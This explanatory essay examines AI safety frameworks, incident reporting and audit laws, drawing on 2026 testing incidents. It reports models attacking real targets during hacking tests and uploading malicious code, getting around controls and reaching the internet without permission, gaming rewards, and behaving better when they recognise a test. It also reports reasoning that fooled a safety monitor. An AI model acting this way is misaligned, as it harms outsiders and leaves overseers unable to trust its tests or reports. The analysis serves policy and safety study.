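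| UK AISI | A barrier between the models and its other systems | Live monitoring of what models did on the open internet |

The companies had foreseen the broad danger. Cyberattack is a standard risk area in their frameworks, and Anthropic had already described milder cases of reckless behaviour in its published model reports. But neither the companies nor AISI had prepared properly for a test that would itself harm outsiders. Anthropic wrote in September that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, and AISI had not expected behaviour this extensive and severe. The accounts mainly describe missing safeguards, and a company could have lacked them while correctly applying every threshold in its framework.

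Testing was also part of the cause. Testers switch off the filters that protect the public so they can see everything a model can do and judge whether it has reached a cyber threshold. The *Dali*'s automatic shutdown similarly protected the engine but endangered the ship. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT users get. There was a good reason to switch the filters off, but somebody then needed to ask what would happen if a model reached the internet without them.

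That question was easier to think of in some cases than in others. OpenAI's models combined several previously unknown software flaws, a route that even a careful team might have missed. At Anthropic's contractor, the connection was simply open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

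### Old judgements and misleading records

AISI's account also shows an assumption going out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The Key Bridge's owner made much the same mistake about ships, but over four decades. AISI had also thought it unnecessary to tell the models to leave outsiders alone, because their developers had trained them to behave well. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

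Records can mislead in a new way when the AI system writes some of them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies use other models to monitor it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences.

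In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. Anthropic had also missed an incident. Its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and it found the fourth only after identifying a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

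### Models that recognise a test

A framework relies on tests to place a model above or below a threshold. If a model can tell when it is taking a test and behaves better then, a good result means less. In the first section's invented hazard search, a pass raised confidence from 80% to about 93%. Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises half of its tests and then passes as often as a safe one, 95% of the time instead of 30%. Its chance of passing becomes:

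0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%

Of 100 models, 76 safe ones and 12.5 unsafe ones would now pass on average, so a pass raises confidence that a model is safe only to about 86%. If unsafe models recognised every test, confidence after a pass would be 80%, the same as before the test.

The 2026 incidents complicate this picture, because models sometimes behave worse when they think they are in a simulation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. The figures may therefore overstate the harm they would do to real people, or understate it if the improvement is in the models' ability to spot a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on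 whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being watched, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The claim that Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation is still a poor excuse for its attacks. When Anthropic edited the record of the original incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. This seems sensible, since a model that attacks whenever it can convince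 itself that it is in a simulation is dangerous in the real world.

Better tests may recover some of the lost evidence. AISI has developed test scenarios that none of the models it tried could reliably tell apart from real use (Souly, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). But AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage its developers only when confident of succeeding, and that these tests might not catch it.

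### Would a safety case help?

Some developers' frameworks now mention safety cases, and AISI made them a research topic in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. Most AI safety cases concern the moment of release, and argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards would contain them. By comparison, the paper notes, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. The paper warns that an argument assembled at the end could become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", or what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case".

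Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias is similar. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risk, collected throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticizing the weak version used in AI. The reply is partly fair, but defenders of safety cases have blamed improper use before, and Habli himself helped write the review that found so little evidence that safety cases work.

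The 2026 incidents give this criticism some support. The models did their damage during testing, some of them before release, and a safety case that begins with release does not cover that period. A probable cause arose even earlier, during the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic made two versions, one of which included exercises that taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without them scored slightly worse on tests of behaviour, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, and has since called the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. A safety case that covered training would have had to record and justify the choice, though the justification might well have satisfied a reviewer at the time because the test scores looked acceptable.

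Writers of AI safety cases also have to decide which harms count. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential proposal considers only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The malicious package fell far short of that scale, so an analyst who followed the definition strictly could have left it out, even though the same reckless behavior by a more capable model might do much greater damage.

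Greenblatt's advice would not have been enough either. Anthropic collected a lot of evidence about Mythos 5 before release, but had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether the internet was real. Somebody has to think of a hazard before anyone can collect evidence about it. Writing an argument can help people think of hazards if they have to explain why the evidence is sufficient, but can get in the way if they only have to produce a document.

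### Have frameworks slowed anyone down?

Frameworks have led to real tests and at least one delay. Astra is the best example, because OpenAI had named the risk and set the threshold in advance, then slowed a valuable product because of a test result. The framework may not be the only cause, though. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident only 17 days earlier, and a company in that position has other reasons to be careful with a model that is good at hacking.

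Other delays began when staff noticed faults. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident, and restarted a larger run only on 28 August. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training because a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of OpenAI, wrote that its pauses were more than empty talk, but that a sceptic could reasonably suspect the company would have had to do most of this anyway.

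We can't know how 2026 would have gone without the frameworks, but events at OpenAI that year allow a rough comparison between a danger that had a threshold and one that did not. When tests suggested that Astra might be Critical, the company reached a conclusion within days and announced it the next morning. No threshold covered what an internal team had seen in late May, when a model left messages for others and got onto the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the resulting outage in July did not recognize the significance of this behavior, and they let the hacking tests resume.

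## Do AI codes and laws reward compliance or safety?

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and a company that broke one risked little more than bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from a large AI developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All of these rules rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the American think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

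### Who checks what

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission, which enforces the Act through its AI Office, can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

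The three state laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws share much of their wording. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of California's SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

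| Instrument | What the checker looks at | Who checks | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Framework, reports on each model, the model itself if necessary | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Act, the Code, and the company's own criteria for acceptable risk |
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General can sue | The statute and the company's own framework |
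| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The statute, the company's own framework, and any rules the office makes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus internal controls | An auditor hired by the company; the Attorney General can sue | The statute and the company's own framework |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the text closer to California's law. The final act still differs from California's in places, and it gives the new office power to make rules, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*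 (2026).

### Describing an approach or judging a risk

A company can meet some of these duties with a document alone. Before it releases a new model in California, it must publish a report that gives its website, the release date and the languages the model supports, none of which requires any analysis. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, so it needs to have made some, but the law doesn't specify how thorough they must be or what result should stop a release.

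The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The sentence "We decide case by case whether to involve outside assessors" describes an approach. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses stronger wording, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. One sentence per topic would probably not meet that requirement, and the new office could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough.

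Of the four instruments, the EU Code comes closest to requiring a safety argument. In its first commitment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories adopt a framework to ensure that the systemic risks from their models "are acceptable". They therefore have to reach a conclusion about the risk, not only describe a procedure. According to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they will also often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

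However, the company decides what "acceptable" means. Martino Lena points out that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. Her example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether it could have done it. OpenAI chose to count each refusal as a success at the task, which was cautious but not required.

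How a developer counts refusals can decide the result of a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. With a threshold of 50%, two companies whose models gave identical answers could reach opposite conclusions about whether extra safeguards were needed. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make choices like this, so that each company would have to state what it chose and why.

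### What counts as an incident

Incident reports depend less on what a company has promised. The state laws list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
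- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. California allows companies 15 days to report an incident, according to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe one has happened. All three states cut the limit to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

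On a plain reading, these definitions would have missed most of the harm models did during tests in the summer of 2026. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the model had not deceived Anthropic. In the British test it invented people to pressure a stranger, but the fourth definition covers only deception of the developer. OpenAI's models came closer to meeting it, since they got around OpenAI's controls. Whether that was reportable would depend on whether they used deception and how much their behaviour revealed about catastrophic risk.

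The companies published accounts of these incidents anyway. But when a law requires reports mainly after deaths, companies can choose whether to report near misses.

### Why vague promises are safer to make

Suppose two companies each skip an outside test to meet a launch date. One had written in its framework that an outside laboratory would test every new model before release, while the other had written only that it would consider outside testing where appropriate. Only the first has broken the law, so a lawyer who reviews the next framework will recommend the second wording.

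SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, calls this too little to deter anyone. She reports that Anthropic was approaching annual revenue of $20 billion. At that rate it would earn the maximum fine in:

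$1,000,000 ÷ ($20,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes

Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million for later violations, but even that is too small to be a strong reason to write vaguely. The prospect of a public lawsuit by a state attorney general probably matters more.

Gallagher's main example is Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher says the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. SB 53 may still constrain the voluntary policy somewhat, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it doesn't prevent a company from openly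 weakening a promise.

The law also would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its old commitment to pause, even if that commitment had been in a binding document. A company may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is better than letting companies edit their frameworks silently, but it does little to stop them from abandoning a commitment.

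Precise promises also have a drawback. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. But when a test result would force a company to stop, everyone running the test knows which result the company wants. Stricter wording would therefore do more good if someone outside the company could check the result.

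### Three alleged breaches

The Midas Project has accused several companies of breaking their frameworks. Gallagher describes three disputes over particular models, along with the companies' answers.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

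OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability "High". The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two commentators who examined the framework's text, did not find it ambiguous.

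The same month, Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that additional evaluations had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the upgraded mode had been running on a new model.

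The case against xAI is the strongest, because anybody could compare 71.9 with 50, but it came before SB 53 took effect. The other two disputes depend on what a sentence means or on facts that only the company has, and Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle them before a model is released. California's Attorney General could take such a case to court afterwards. None of the three allegations shows that a model was dangerous, and a court could rule on all of them without determining whether any model was.

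### A framework anyone can copy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has put its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in the public domain, so companies can use the ready-made text without asking. The draft marks which passages come from the EU Code, SB 53 or neither. Some parts are left for the company to fill in. For example, a list of the points in training at which a company would test its model is followed by the instruction to "add justification for chosen trigger points".

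A template like this can help a company that has never written a framework, just as a checklist helped hospitals that had been skipping basic steps. It reminds the writer to cover topics such as loss of control and the theft of model weights. If several companies use the same headings, a regulator can also compare their answers more easily.

The template becomes a problem where it supplies the answers. The August 2025 version includes a sample threshold for hacking, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warned that the safeguards it listed might not be sufficient for the level of risk, and told companies they could choose others. A company in a hurry could keep the number and the safeguards, delete the warning, and appear to have judged the risk when nobody there had.

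Copying METR's template would not satisfy the EU Code either, by METR's own account. The Code calls for a state-of-the-art framework that keeps risks acceptable, and METR wrote in November 2025 that it did not believe its template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. One revision also narrowed what the template prompts a writer to consider. In August, the passage on identifying risks gave examples such as critical infrastructure, economic security and concentration of power, but by November it listed only broad categories.

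Once a good template exists, a complete framework is weaker evidence of care, because a company could have copied it. A reader can look for signs of copying by asking which sentences would have to change if another company's name were at the top. Although a description of who signs off on a release may be much the same everywhere, the reasons for a threshold should differ between companies, since they ought to refer to what each company's models did in its own tests.

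### When meeting a standard counts as meeting the law

METR's template has no legal force, but some European standards do. The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 40, if a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal.

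CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for the standards, missed their original target of April 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

The presumption resembles the argument from compliance but has legal force, though an authority can still challenge it. Like other fixed rules, it lets a small firm know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. The words "as far as the standard covers them" are the main protection against a gap like the one in TEPCO's tsunami method, but they help only if somebody notices that the standard omits something.

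Martino Lena describes the Code of Practice as creating a similar presumption for general-purpose models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe it more modestly, as a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with the Act.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year for an "audit of compliance". According to CSIS, New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation from its bill after fierce opposition, and California added it in July 2025 and then removed it.

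The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. These tasks test whether the company followed the prescribed steps, and the auditor does not have to judge whether they were the right steps or whether the models are safe. Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass an audit of its compliance framework because she thinks the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

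This kind of audit could still catch something important. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the hacking tests that went wrong in July 2026. If OpenAI had promised in a framework to monitor such tests, an auditor could have found the gap by comparing the promise with the logs. The audit is more useful when the company has promised more, which gives the company another reason to promise little.

The law partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors misreported pollution. The law also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. The company must hand over the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it may restrict note-taking and copying, and it may send the state a copy of the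 report with passages blacked out.

It isn't clear who will do these audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated set of controls but have little experience of frontier models. Evaluation laboratories understand the models, but they test them instead of certifying compliance, and many have research ties to the companies. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance firm, so they would benefit if the profession grew. They may also overstate the laboratories' conflict of interest, because the law bars a financial interest and not every research tie involves one.

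Other states are trying to establish AI auditing as a profession first. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. One asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and the other creates a register and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

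### What auditors think they can check

People who already audit AI systems are cautious about what they can find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Auditors "need access to people, primarily", he said. The Illinois law guarantees access to materials but does not mention interviews. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand.

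The behaviour an auditor sees may not be typical of the model. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer ones no longer do this and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

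Chiodo would sample what a model does when it has no cues that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that reading random conversations would reveal new problems before they happen. Both could be right, because a sample of ordinary use can show whether a model behaves differently outside its tests, but it can only contain hazards that have already appeared. Auditors can't yet use these methods to certify that a model is safe.

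### Who should judge?

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, makes the main case for SB 53, together with twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that a government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, and makes them disclose evidence that later laws can use. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. (One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another the California office that receives the incident reports.)

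SB 53 is a sensible way to collect evidence, and it has some protection against becoming outdated because a state department must recommend changes to its main definitions every year. But it does much less to verify what companies report. It creates no new power to test a model or visit a laboratory, and the Office of Emergency Services reviews reports that the companies write. Beyond that, California depends on outsiders who read the published documents and on employees who report problems, and the law's special protection covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical incidents. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs stronger means of evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

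Others want evaluators inside the companies. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Hungary has proposed placing EU teams in the laboratories. Evaluators on site might notice a hazard that no document mentions, such as a test environment with an open internet connection. They might also become friends with the staff they evaluate, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company can also change a voluntary offer. Martino Lena notes that, only days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

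A government could go further and require its approval before a release. The White House briefly considered this after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, and Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser, spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Compulsory approval would take the decision away from the company that profits from the release. But officials would need a way to tell when a model had been proven safe, and the auditors say nobody has one. A check at release would also miss any harm done during testing.

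Opponents of these rules fear that companies will spend money on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. The Trump administration has attacked "red tape and onerous regulation" and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Carnegie group and later joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53 for not being prescriptive, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The current laws mostly require what companies with more than $500 million in revenue already did, so they probably impose only modest costs on those companies and add only a modest amount of safety.

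Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators should not write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should write them either. Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under a federal regulator and auditors check that companies follow them. Because companies would not choose their own rules, this would remove the reward for vague promises, but it would not by itself settle what the rules should contain. Accountants knew how to count money long before regulators standardised their methods, while the people who test AI models still disagree about what a refusal means.
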